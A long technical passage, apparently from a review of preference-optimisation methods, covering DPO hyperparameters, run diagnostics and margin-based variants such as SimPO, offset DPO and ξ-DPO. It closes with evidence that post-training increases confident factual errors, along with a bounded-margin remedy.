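Sampling from the model once may not be enough to keep training stable. In the SQL study, both responses in every pair came from the finetuned model, but the query-only run still got worse over eight passes through the same pairs. Collecting more of these pairs before training did not help. Resampling halfway through could have added the new kinds of invalid query to the dispreferred responses, but the study did not test this.

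Developers of general chat models disagree about how much the source of the responses matters. According to Lambert, the work around Tülu 3 suggested that some of the responses should come from the model being trained. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) treats the difference in quality between the two responses as more important. SmolLM3, another open model, was trained on responses from Qwen3 32B paired with responses from Qwen3 0.6B, the same method used for Olmo 3. Both models succeeded, which shows that general improvement does not always require responses from the model being trained. For factual pairs, the FLAME results are a reason to be cautious about using preferred answers from a better-informed source.

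### Settings in published recipes

The table lists settings from research experiments and open-model recipes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) study how the choice of responses affects the result. All rows use the summed loss unless marked as averaged.

| Source | β | Peak learning rate | Other settings |
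|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, Pythia 1B to 6.9B | Seven values | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | Batch of 128, one pass |
| Wu and colleagues, Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B | 0.1 as the base value | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | Batch of 64, one pass |
| *Tulu 3*, 8B and 70B | Averaged loss | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | Larger batch for the 70B model |
| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | Averaged loss, several values | Several values | Batch of 32, one pass |
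| *What Matters in Data for DPO?* | 0.1 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | Batch of 32, two passes |
| *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Tülu 3 8B | 0.1 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | Three passes |
| Liu and colleagues, 6.7B to 15B | 0.1 | $10^{-6}$, or $7 \times 10^{-7}$ above 10B | Batch of 64, eight passes |
| Rho, Qwen2.5 7B with LoRA | 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 32 pairs per GPU per update, one pass |
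| *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Qwen3 | Grid | Grid | Linear schedule, 10% warm-up |
| Thinking Machines, general advice | 0.1 to start | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | Short supervised stage if needed |

Researchers often set β to 0.1, partly because several teams took that value from the original DPO experiments. It is a reasonable first value for a summed loss, but it is not especially suited to factual answers. Published settings can also contain mistakes. *3D-Properties* gives two learning rates for the same setup, $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The sampling-quality study reports a total batch size of 4 with gradients accumulated over 8 steps, which is impossible because each update would include at least 8 pairs.

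### Diagnosing a run

Before training, a developer should check whether the loss sums or averages the log-probabilities over tokens. At the first step, both implicit rewards should be zero, and the loss should be 0.693 for ordinary DPO without label smoothing. Dropout and other random layers can cause small differences, but a large difference suggests an error in the reference model or the log-probabilities.

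During training, it helps to save a checkpoint at least every quarter of a pass and have each one answer the same held-out questions. For these answers, the developer can record:

1. The number of correct and incorrect claims, and how often the model abstains.
2. The average length and the share of repetitive or malformed answers.
3. The average log-ratio, which estimates the KL divergence if the answers are sampled at temperature 1 without restricting the choice of tokens.

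The table gives a likely cause for each pattern and a first change to try. The suggestions are inferences from the experiments and calculations above, and no study here compared them directly. It is best to change one setting at a time, restart from the same reference model and repeat close comparisons with another random seed.

| Pattern | Likely cause | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| The loss or gradient spikes on a few steps | A corrupt or very long pair, or an uncapped weight | Inspect those batches, then clip gradients or cap the weight |
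| The loss stays near 0.693 and the KL divergence stays near zero | The learning rate is too low | Raise the learning rate |
| The loss stays near 0.693 but the KL divergence grows | β is too small for an averaged loss | Raise β to suit the averaged loss |
| Margins grow on training pairs but not on held-out pairs | Memorisation | Use fewer passes or more varied pairs |
| Reward accuracy approaches 100% almost immediately | An easy difference in source, style or length | Compare the two sides of the dataset and remove the difference |
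| The preferred reward falls and correct answers become rarer | Harmful likelihood displacement | Add a small supervised loss on the correct response |
| The preferred reward falls but factual scores improve | Movement towards other correct wordings, or more abstention | Keep the settings and check the claim and abstention counts |
| The KL divergence grows and task scores fall after an early peak | Overoptimisation | Return to the best checkpoint, then try a larger β or fresh pairs |
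| Answers get longer without gaining correct claims | Preferred responses are longer | Match lengths within pairs |
| Repetition or malformed output increases | Updates are too large, or the push on dispreferred responses is too strong | Lower the learning rate, then try a larger β |
| Every nearby value of β gives a similar, poor score | The pairs lack the information that the task needs | Change the responses or labels before searching further |

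## Losses that set or rescale the margin

In ordinary DPO, the weight on a pair starts at one half and falls as soon as the preferred response pulls ahead. Several later losses first subtract a number, the target margin, from the reward margin, so a pair keeps a large weight until the preferred response wins by that amount. With $t$ for the target, the loss and gradient weight for one pair are

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m - t), \qquad \text{weight} = \sigma(t - m).$$

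For a pair with a margin of 0.5, the weight is $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$ in ordinary DPO and $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$ with a target margin of 1.

| Reward margin | No target | Target of 1 | Target of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.12 |

Training continues past the target. The weight is one half at the target and falls smoothly beyond it, so a pair whose preferred response always wins still has no finite best margin, unlike in IPO. When labels sometimes disagree, a target raises the best margin. For example, if a checker mislabels 10 per cent of otherwise similar pairs, a target of 1 raises the best margin from 2.2 to 3.1.

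The extra weight can go to pairs that need no more training. In an earlier example with β = 0.1, the model gave Canberra a probability of 0.98 and Sydney 0.01, but the margin was only 0.53. A target of 1 raises the weight on that pair from 0.37 to 0.62, and reaching it would require multiplying the original odds by 22,000, a gap of 10 nats. A very large target would keep every weight close to 1 for most of training. The loss would then resemble unlikelihood training, an unweighted method that produced degenerate summaries in the original DPO experiments.

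Target margins are about as old as DPO. The survey of DPO methods by Liu and colleagues describes SLiC-HF, whose loss includes the term $\max(0,\, \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x))$. This term is zero once the log-probability of the preferred response exceeds that of the other by at least $\delta$, whereas the logistic losses only approach zero as the margin grows. The survey also describes preference ranking optimisation, which has no target but multiplies log-probabilities by differences in reward, so that responses far apart in quality count for more.

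### Offset DPO: a target from the size of the preference

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, set the target according to how much better the preferred response is. They give hallucination as an example of a serious error in a summary, and a poor choice of synonym as a minor one. Ordinary DPO uses only the order of the two responses, so it treats these errors alike. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are quality scores from people or a classifier, the loss is

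$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log \sigma(m - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f(s_w - s_l).$$

Here $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. In the main experiments, $f$ is the logarithm and $\alpha$ is 1. Writing $d$ for the score difference, the loss then simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = \log\big(1 + d\, e^{-m}\big),$$

and the weight at the start of training is $d/(1+d)$. A difference of 1 gives ordinary DPO. A difference of 6 gives a target of 1.8 and a starting weight of 0.86, while a difference of 0.1 gives a target of −2.3 and a starting weight of 0.09. Offset DPO can therefore demand less than DPO as well as more. In the team's film-review experiment the scores ran from 0 to 2, so every pair less than one point apart had a negative target.

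That experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write positive reviews at 14 values of β, with 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 preference pairs. Amini and colleagues identified the runs with the best trade-offs between positive sentiment and KL divergence from the starting model. Offset DPO produced all of these runs with the smallest and largest datasets and 66 per cent of them with the middle one. When the team trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to avoid toxic text with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO made little difference, while offset DPO almost halved toxicity. With 10,000 pairs, the gap between the two methods was much smaller.

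With the logarithm as $f$, models reached a sentiment score of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, whereas with the unscaled difference they needed a divergence of about 1 for the same score.

The third task, summarising Reddit posts, used quality ratings on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 preferred offset DPO's summaries to DPO's in 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 per cent of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62 per cent result clearly differs from a tie.

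### SimPO: average log-probabilities and a fixed target

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model, averaged log-probabilities over tokens and gave every pair the same target $\gamma$. If $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and dispreferred responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big).$$

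One motive for changing the DPO loss is that a positive DPO margin does not mean the model now favours the preferred response. In one DPO run, the model gave the dispreferred response a higher average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs with a positive margin.

The table shows both losses for the three Canberra cases after training, with β = 0.1 for DPO and β = 2 and γ = 1 for SimPO.

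| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, Sydney | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.05, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.10 |
| DPO margin | 0.081 | 0.173 | −0.081 |
| DPO weight | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| SimPO margin, before subtracting γ | 0.24 | −5.5 | 4.2 |
| SimPO weight | 0.68 | 0.999 | 0.04 |

DPO gives the three pairs almost equal weights, with the lowest on case B, where the model is still wrong. SimPO gives the most weight to case B and almost none to case C, where the model is already right. This is an advantage for one-word answers. The target is also modest here, since the model reaches it when Canberra is $e^{\gamma/\beta} = 1.65$ times as likely as Sydney.

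The advantage is less certain when the answers differ in length, because predictable words raise a response's average log-probability. Suppose the model gives the one-word answer "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and begins with "Sydney" with a probability of 0.2. If nine more tokens follow "Sydney", each with a probability of 0.95, that response averages −0.21 nats per token, against −0.36 for "Canberra". SimPO would then score the false answer higher, although the model is 3.5 times as likely to answer "Canberra" as to begin with "Sydney". Meng and colleagues had good reason to average, since their models wrote long, repetitive text without it. Giving both answers in a factual pair the same format is safer.

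### DPO's built-in target

Meng and colleagues also point out that DPO already contains a target for each pair. Let $\ell_\theta$ be the preferred response's log-probability minus the dispreferred one's under the policy, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. The DPO margin is then

$$m = \beta\,\ell_\theta - t_{\text{ref}}, \qquad t_{\text{ref}} = \beta\,\ell_{\text{ref}}.$$

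At β = 0.1, this built-in target is −0.07 in case A, −0.45 in case B and 0.29 in case C. It is lowest where the reference model is most wrong, which explains the premature satisfaction described earlier.

The team removed SimPO's features one at a time and added them to DPO to find out which change helped. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with its own responses. The table gives win rates adjusted for response length. One Mistral 7B model had only supervised finetuning on public data before this training, and the other was Mistral's own instruction-tuned release.

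| Loss | Mistral, supervised finetuning only | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with a fixed target | 15.2% | 23.0% |
| DPO with length averaging | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| SimPO without length averaging | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| SimPO without a target | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |

The target raised SimPO's win rate by 4.7 points on the first model and 1.2 on the second, where the standard error of a win rate is about 1.4. It did not improve DPO on the first model and lowered its score on the second. Length averaging affected SimPO much more than the target did, and on the first model DPO with length averaging did about as well as SimPO. These results give little reason to add a fixed target to ordinary DPO.

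As γ increased, reward accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but the win rate rose and then fell, and the preferred responses became less probable on average. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) also reports likelihood displacement in its SimPO runs. SimPO doesn't use a reference model, so developers who use it should keep a frozen copy of the starting model to measure how far the policy has moved.

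### α-DPO: a target that moves with the margin

A fixed γ treats every pair alike. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaDPO*, start from SimPO's margin, $u$, and give each pair its own target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\alpha\text{-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(u - [\gamma + \alpha M^*]\big).$$

$M^*$ is the pair's DPO margin, measured in standard deviations above or below the dataset average. The calculation treats the bracketed target as a constant at each step, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing the target directly. With $\alpha = 0$, the method is SimPO. With $\gamma = 1$ and an illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.1, the target is 1.2 for a pair two standard deviations above the average and 0.8 for a pair two below.

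The target is therefore highest for the pairs that have already moved furthest from the reference model. If training does little to correct a misconception, its margin and target both stay low. The reverse might be preferable for factual pairs, although the effect is small when α is small.

Wu and colleagues justify γ by interpreting SimPO as DPO with a reference model that gives every token the same probability. This does not explain why γ should be positive, because such a model gives every response the same average log-probability, whatever its length. The difference between the two averages, and therefore γ, would be zero. Developers still have to find γ by experiment, and α-DPO adds a second setting and brings back the reference model.

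### ξ-DPO: one threshold taken from the data

*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies why β and γ are hard to set in SimPO. If γ is ignored, the push on a pair is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta(a_w - a_l))$, where $a_w$ and $a_l$ are again the average log-probabilities. When the preferred response is ahead by 0.5 nats per token, the push is 0.38 at β = 5 but only 0.07 at β = 10. A larger β therefore largely removes well-separated pairs from training and strengthens the push on badly ordered ones. The paper uses this to explain the earlier finding by Wu and colleagues that the best β depends on how different the two responses are.

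They also varied γ on two kinds of data with Pythia 2.8B. In the table, γ/β is how far the preferred response's average log-probability must exceed the rejected response's, in nats per token, for the pair to reach its target.

| Pairs | β | γ | γ/β | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar responses | 2 | 6, 3, 1 | 3, 1.5, 0.5 | 3.2%, 46.9%, 49.5% |
| Very different responses | 10 | 6, 3, 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 31.5%, 30.7%, 30.2% |

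Fan and colleagues conclude that γ matters more when the responses are similar. But β also changed between the two rows, so the γ/β ratios in the first row are five times as large. The only collapse occurred at a ratio of 3, where the preferred response's tokens must be on average 20 times as probable as the other response's. Meng and colleagues' main experiments used ratios between 0.12 and 0.8. *Dr. SoW* (2024), a study that uses SimPO to compare ways of scoring data, fixed the ratio at 0.3 because changing it had little effect, but searched for a new β and learning rate on every dataset to allow for what it calls SimPO's training instability. These results suggest that moderate values of γ/β are fairly safe and that β and the learning rate need more attention.

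ξ-DPO replaces both coefficients with a threshold on a ratio:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\xi} = \text{LeakyReLU}\left(\xi - \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}\right)^2.$$

The LeakyReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero, so pairs beyond the threshold have almost no effect. Any β would cancel, because it would multiply the top and bottom of the ratio equally. The ratio lies between −1 and 1. For example, it is 0.33 if the averages are −0.5 and −1.0 nats.

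Developers use the starting model to compute this ratio for every training pair, then choose ξ from the results. Fan and colleagues used the 95th percentile when a strong reward model chose the pairs and the 99.9th when a weaker one did. Their thresholds ranged from 0.28 to 0.9. A pair reaches a threshold of 0.35 when the dispreferred response's average log-probability is about twice as far below zero as the preferred one's, and 0.9 when it is 19 times as far. Few pairs would reach 0.9, so that threshold hardly limits training.

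Small changes in the percentile had little effect. Moving from the 90th to the 95th raised the length-controlled win rate on Llama 3 from 56.4 to 57.5 per cent. Removing the LeakyReLU lowered the win rate to 21.7 per cent, below the model's 24.0 per cent before training. Without it, the squared loss pulls well-separated pairs back towards the threshold, making good responses less likely and bad ones more likely.

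Fan and colleagues also report that the preferred reward rises during ξ-DPO training, whereas both rewards fall under α-DPO. If the curves plot ξ-DPO's ratio rewards, the preferred response's log-probability could still be falling, because the two ratio rewards always add up to −1 and one must rise whenever the other falls. In that case, the reported rise does not establish that ξ-DPO prevents likelihood displacement.

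The table gives their AlpacaEval 2 results, with the length-controlled win rate first and the unadjusted one second.

| Model | DPO | SimPO | α-DPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40.2, 38.1 | 43.8, 38.0 | 46.6, 38.1 | 47.1, 39.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, pairs from a stronger reward model | 51.9, 50.8 | 55.6, 49.6 | 58.7, 51.1 | 57.5, 50.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.3, 17.9 | 30.2, 32.1 | 32.3, 32.6 | 33.2, 36.5 |
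| Gemma 2 9B | 70.4, 66.9 | 72.4, 65.0 | 73.4, 66.1 | 75.4, 67.5 |

The newer methods beat DPO on the length-controlled measure. On the unadjusted measure, DPO is within about a point of ξ-DPO in every row except Mistral's. The DPO baseline also looks weakest in the Mistral row, because Meng and colleagues had reported 26.8 and 24.9 per cent for DPO on the same model. The two DPO baselines differ by about 7 points, which is more than the three newer methods differ from one another.

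### A learned scale for each prompt

Some prompts are vague enough that people's preferences say little about which response is better. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) combine a target based on preference strength with a scale $q$ for each prompt. Let $k$ be the strength that labellers recorded and $\tau$ a coefficient, so the target is $\tau k$. They compare two expressions inside the logistic function:

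$$\underbrace{\frac{m}{q} - \tau k}_{\text{divide, then subtract}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{m - \tau k}{q}}_{\text{subtract, then divide}}.$$

Dividing the margin by the scale before subtracting the target gives $m/q - \tau k$. This is positive only when $m$ exceeds $q \tau k$, so the scale changes the margin that a pair needs. Subtracting first gives $(m - \tau k)/q$, which leaves the required margin at $\tau k$ and changes how sharply the loss responds on either side of it. With a margin of 1.5, a target of 1 and a scale of 2, the first expression is −0.25, so the pair is short of the margin it needs, while the second is +0.25, so the pair has passed it.

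Most prompts have only one pair, which is not enough to estimate a separate scale. Khorasani and colleagues therefore divide the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary models, each on four of the groups. They calculate each pair's margin with the model that was not trained on its prompt, then fit a small network that uses features of the prompt to predict a $q$ between 0.5 and 2. Their strongest method subtracts first, averages log-ratios over tokens, and keeps the reference model.

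They trained Llama 3.1 8B on human preferences from the public HelpSteer3 dataset and used the Skywork reward model to compare each method's responses with DPO's. Ties counted as half a win.

| Method | 400 prompts | 800 other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Offset DPO | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| Strength-based target, no scale | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| SimPO | 61.0% | 58.9% |
| Divide, then subtract | 54.5% | 53.3% |
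| Subtract, then divide | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Subtract, then divide, with length averaging | 68.0% | 65.3% |
| The same with the scale fixed at 1 | 62.0% | 56.6% |

The team picked its best method using the 400 prompts, so the result on the other 800 is the better estimate. The learned scale added about 9 points on those 800. It is less clear which order of operations is better, since dividing first did slightly better on the 800 prompts with a 1-billion-parameter model. Targets alone brought small gains, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for offset DPO on the 800 prompts includes no difference.

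Khorasani and colleagues did not retune every competing method, and all runs used one random seed. The competing method β-DPO won less than 9 per cent of comparisons, and its responses were more than twice as long as DPO's, which suggests its settings were poorly suited to this model. The five auxiliary models also substantially increase the compute needed for training. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the best method won 21.6 per cent of comparisons after adjusting for length, compared with 16.4 for DPO and 15.3 for SimPO. SimPO had scored higher than DPO with a different judge and set of prompts.

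A learned scale tends to give a larger $q$, and so a softer loss, to prompts where the auxiliary models fall short of the target. Some of those prompts may be ambiguous, but others may be clear factual questions on which the model is confidently wrong, and softening the loss there could be unwanted. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that the scale can reflect errors in the auxiliary models as well as uncertainty among labellers.

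### What a target could measure in factual pairs

F-DPO, from *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), is the most direct test of a target margin for hallucination. It labels each response as factual or hallucinated and swaps the pair if the hallucinated response was preferred over a factual one. It then subtracts a fixed target $\lambda$ from the margin when the preferred response is factual and the other is not. All other pairs keep the ordinary DPO loss.

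F-DPO therefore gives factual differences priority in a mixed dataset. If every pair contains one correct and one hallucinated response, the method becomes DPO with a fixed target. Adding a fixed target did not help Meng and colleagues' DPO models, although they tested it on general chat.

A binary label also treats a biography with one wrong date like one that is mostly invented. Offset DPO could distinguish them by using the number of false claims as the score, but the units would matter. Suppose two biographies make ten claims each, with one false claim in the preferred biography and five in the other. The difference is 4 as a count, or 0.4 as a share of claims. With the logarithmic offset, the count gives a target of 1.4 and a starting weight of 0.80, while the share gives a target of −0.9 and a starting weight of 0.29. A developer would have to choose the scale deliberately. Counts also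 tend to grow with length, so a long response could get a large target just because it contains more claims of every kind.

Severity is harder to score. A wrong drug dose is usually worse than a wrong birthplace, but a fact-checker that only marks claims as true or false does not record the difference. If a developer gives the dose error a score difference of 9 and the birthplace error 1, the logarithmic offset gives the dose pair 1.8 times the weight of the birthplace pair at the start, and 6.5 times once both margins have reached 3. Training would therefore push harder against the serious error, and for longer. A wrong label would also do more harm, because a mislabelled pair with a high severity score would push the model strongly towards the false answer.

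No one appears to have tested a target margin scaled by the number or severity of false claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) does something similar, but uses the difference in factual precision (the share of claims that a checker supports) only to choose pairs. It samples ten responses per prompt and keeps the pair with the largest difference. The difference must exceed 0.1, and the lengths must be within about 10 per cent of each other. It trained on all 3,700 remaining pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, which does not depend on the size of this difference.

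Length averaging already dilutes a one-word correction in a long response, and a fixed target makes this worse. With β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO's target is a lead of 0.5 nats per token, or 100 nats in total for two 200-token biographies. If the biographies differ only in a date, that one token would have to supply nearly all of the lead. Correcting the date can never bring the pair close to its target, so the loss keeps changing the probabilities of the surrounding text. Fan and colleagues' method of setting the threshold from the data would give a lower value here, but it measures probability under the starting model, not how serious an error is.

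A larger margin may also not be desirable when the model does not know the fact. *The Alignment Paradox* argues that DPO margins on unfamiliar facts already grow without limit, and proposes capping the margin according to the model's uncertainty instead of setting a target to exceed.

### Well-tuned DPO and the choice of judge

The gap between DPO and other methods often shrinks when researchers tune all of them. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) found that DPO, length-averaged DPO and SimPO scored within 0.05 points of one another at their best settings. SimPO's best model beat DPO's in 51.1 per cent of direct comparisons and lost in 47.5 per cent. But DPO's scores dropped more sharply away from its best settings, so SimPO may be the better choice for a developer who can do only a few runs.

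*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tried SimPO with four combinations of β and γ on an 8-billion-parameter model. SimPO raised the average score across 11 tests by 5.2 points, about one point less than DPO. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), DPO averaged 4.70 and SimPO 4.59 on SmolLM 3B, while on Llama 3.2 3B DPO averaged 6.45 and SimPO 6.62. Better data can also narrow the gap between the two methods. When Meng and colleagues relabelled their Llama 3 pairs with a stronger reward model, DPO and SimPO had the same unadjusted win rate, 47.5 per cent, though SimPO still led by 5.5 points when the win rate was adjusted for length.

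Most of the evidence for these losses comes from automated judges that compare whole responses, which can prefer a detailed false answer. Meng and colleagues also ran other tests, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and GSM8K, the school mathematics test. In the table, "base" refers to models that had only supervised finetuning on public data before preference training.

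| Model | TruthfulQA: start, DPO, SimPO | GSM8K: start, DPO, SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 40.4, 53.1, 50.7 | 28.1, 21.8, 22.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 66.8, 66.7, 68.4 | 40.5, 40.3, 35.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 45.3, 53.5, 59.5 | 46.3, 38.7, 31.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 51.7, 59.0, 60.7 | 68.7, 49.8, 50.7 |

SimPO beat DPO on TruthfulQA for three of the four models, although the training pairs mainly concerned helpfulness. This is encouraging, but TruthfulQA covers well-known misconceptions, so the result is only weak evidence about accuracy on obscure names and dates. Both methods lowered the mathematics score on every model.

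The main SimPO model based on Llama 3 also lost general knowledge. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 26.0 to 53.7 per cent, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 61.7 to 54.9. At half that learning rate, the win rate reached 44.6 per cent and the MMLU score was 62.3. Gemma 2 9B showed no comparable drop, so the trade-off depends on the model. A developer training on factual pairs can usefully compare DPO with the new loss by training with each on the same pairs, tuning both equally, and counting correct and incorrect claims in the answers to new questions.

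## What widening margins do to confidence in wrong answers

Counts of correct and incorrect claims do not show how confident a model was in each one. A developer can hold back low-probability answers or send them to a person, but this does not catch a false answer with a probability close to 1. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model that is always 90 per cent confident and right 70 per cent of the time has an expected calibration error of 0.2.

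*The Alignment Paradox*, by a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues that post-training (everything after pretraining) is a main cause of confident false answers, and that growing DPO margins are part of the reason.

### Confident errors before and after post-training

The team asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions 22,267 factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA and the rest from TriviaQA. Each model generated its most probable token at every step, and its confidence in an answer was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95 counted as a confident error.

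The table gives the base model's figure first and the tuned model's second. The middle column follows from the team's counts.

| Model | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97, 1,366 | 4%, 25% | 0.097, 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50, 1,768 | 3%, 26% | 0.042, 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38, 596 | 3%, 11% | 0.018, 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56, 560 | 3%, 11% | 0.017, 0.264 |
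| Qwen3 14B | 104, 2,061 | 4%, 23% | 0.066, 0.371 |

Confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold in the tuned models. Confident correct answers also rose, but much more slowly. In one example, Qwen3 8B named Saskatoon instead of Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan, with a confidence of 0.987. Two annotators checked 500 answers counted as confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false.

Part of the rise could come from the chat template, the markers that a tuned model expects around each message. To check this, the team also gave three tuned models a question without the template.

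| Model | Base model | Tuned, with template | Tuned, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. These counts don't support the team's conclusion that changed weights explain most of the increase, because only 51, 15 and 34 per cent of it remains without the template. The printed prompts also differ in that the base models saw two worked examples, while the bare question had none.

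The counts for a single model also vary between experiments. Tuned Mistral 7B has 1,366 confident errors in the first table, 1,630 in the second and 1,615 in a later test. These discrepancies are far too small to explain a tenfold rise, but they are large enough that a difference of a few dozen errors means little.

Other studies support the general finding. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models, with or without the chat template. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compared seven pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Calibration error rose in every pair. For Gemma 3 12B, it rose from 0.02 to 0.53, while accuracy fell from 42.4 to 39.8 per cent.

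### How much of the rise comes from DPO

The Tülu 3 developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, so the team could measure the stages separately. The logit margin in the last column is the gap between the two highest next-token scores, here for the first token of the answer.

| Tülu 3 8B checkpoint | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Logit margin |
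|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% | 1.26 |
| After supervised finetuning | 258 | 8% | 1.47 |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% | 1.78 |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 13% | 2.02 |

DPO added 363 confident errors, more than either of the other stages, although supervised finetuning had already quadrupled their number. DPO also added about 1,800 confident correct answers, roughly five for every new confident error.

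The reported jump for Zephyr is much larger, from 13 confident errors before DPO to 655 after it. This comparison is less useful because the two models wrote answers of very different lengths. The supervised model replied in full sentences, and ordinary variation in wording kept most of its answers below the 0.95 threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the supervised model had 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than its base model's 1,341.

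*The Alignment Paradox* reports a cleaner test, in which the tuned Mistral 7B was trained further with DPO on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with β at 0.1. One pass over the data raised the number of confident errors only from 1,615 to 1,630. Another table in the paper gives 1,641 for the same setting, so the uncertainty is about as large as the effect. After eight passes there were 2,409 confident errors, and accuracy had fallen from 47.8 to 43.8 per cent. Few developers make that many passes, so the eight-pass result is mainly evidence about training for too long.

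Other models responded differently. On a Llama 3.1 checkpoint that had undergone only supervised finetuning, confident errors rose from 102 after one pass to 132 after two. Qwen3 8B showed no runaway growth, and its logit margin stayed at about 2.2.

The team also varied β on Mistral 7B, with one pass in each run.

| β | Confident errors (1,615 before training) | Logit margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
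| 0.05 | 1,701 | 4.07 | 46.8% |
| 0.10 | 1,630 | 3.90 | 47.2% |
| 0.20 | 1,595 | 3.79 | 47.4% |

The direction is as expected if a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The highest and lowest counts differ by 106 errors, about 0.5% of all questions, and at β = 0.20 the model made slightly fewer confident errors than before training.

The choice of pairs had a similar effect. One pass over 3,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data produced 1,718 confident errors, more than any value of β did with UltraFeedback, but the logit margin rose only from 3.61 to 3.67. In the longer UltraFeedback run, the logit margin kept rising between the eighth and tenth passes while confident errors fell from 2,409 to 2,137. The average logit margin therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many confident errors a model makes.

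### A ceiling on the reward margin

The team's remedy, bounded dynamic margin DPO (BDM-DPO), stops rewarding a pair once its reward margin reaches a ceiling $C$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDM}} = -\log \sigma\big(\min(m,\, C)\big), \qquad C = M_0 \exp\left(-\gamma\, \frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\log V}\right).$$

$H_{\text{ref}}$ is the entropy of the reference model's prediction for the first token, and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Entropy measures uncertainty, ranging from zero when one token has all the probability to $\log V$ when all tokens are equally likely, so the ceiling falls as the reference model becomes less certain. The loss is constant above the ceiling, so the pair no longer contributes to the gradient. Unlike IPO, the method doesn't shrink a margin that has grown too large.

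The main text sets $M_0$ to 3.8 and $\gamma$ to 1. The table shows the resulting ceilings for Mistral's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens.

| First-token entropy (nats) | Ceiling on the reward margin | Log-ratio gap at β = 0.1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 3.0 | 2.8 | 28 |
| 10.4 (the maximum) | 1.4 | 14 |

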